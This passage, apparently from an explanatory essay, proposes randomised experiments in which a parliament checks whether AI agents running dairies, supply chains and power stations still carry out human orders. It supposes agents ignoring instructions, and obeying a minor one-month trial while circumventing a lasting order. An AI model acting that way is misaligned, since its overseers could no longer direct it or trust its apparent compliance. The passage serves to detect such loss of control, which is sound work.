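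An order that nobody could have predicted would provide the clearest evidence. Parliament could choose five of South's ten provinces at random and require their dairies to use a different, equally safe feed for one month. If the dairies in exactly those five provinces changed their feed, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation, because there are 252 ways to choose five provinces out of ten. If every owner passed on the instruction but none of the dairies changed their feed, parliament and the owners would learn that they no longer controlled the purchase of feed.

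The investigators would need to repeat the experiment with other goods and with other people giving the instruction. They could give households in five randomly chosen towns vouchers for a food those households rarely buy, and see whether farms and importers supply more of it. An electricity ministry could ask for a different mix of power stations. If nearly every instruction failed in nearly every industry, the investigators would have to find out whether people could do the work without the agents.

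AI agents might comply with a one-month trial because its consequences are minor, but circumvent an order with major consequences. Parliament could test this by making the order permanent in one of the five provinces, chosen at random and announced only after the month ended, and then watching whether the old feed came back.
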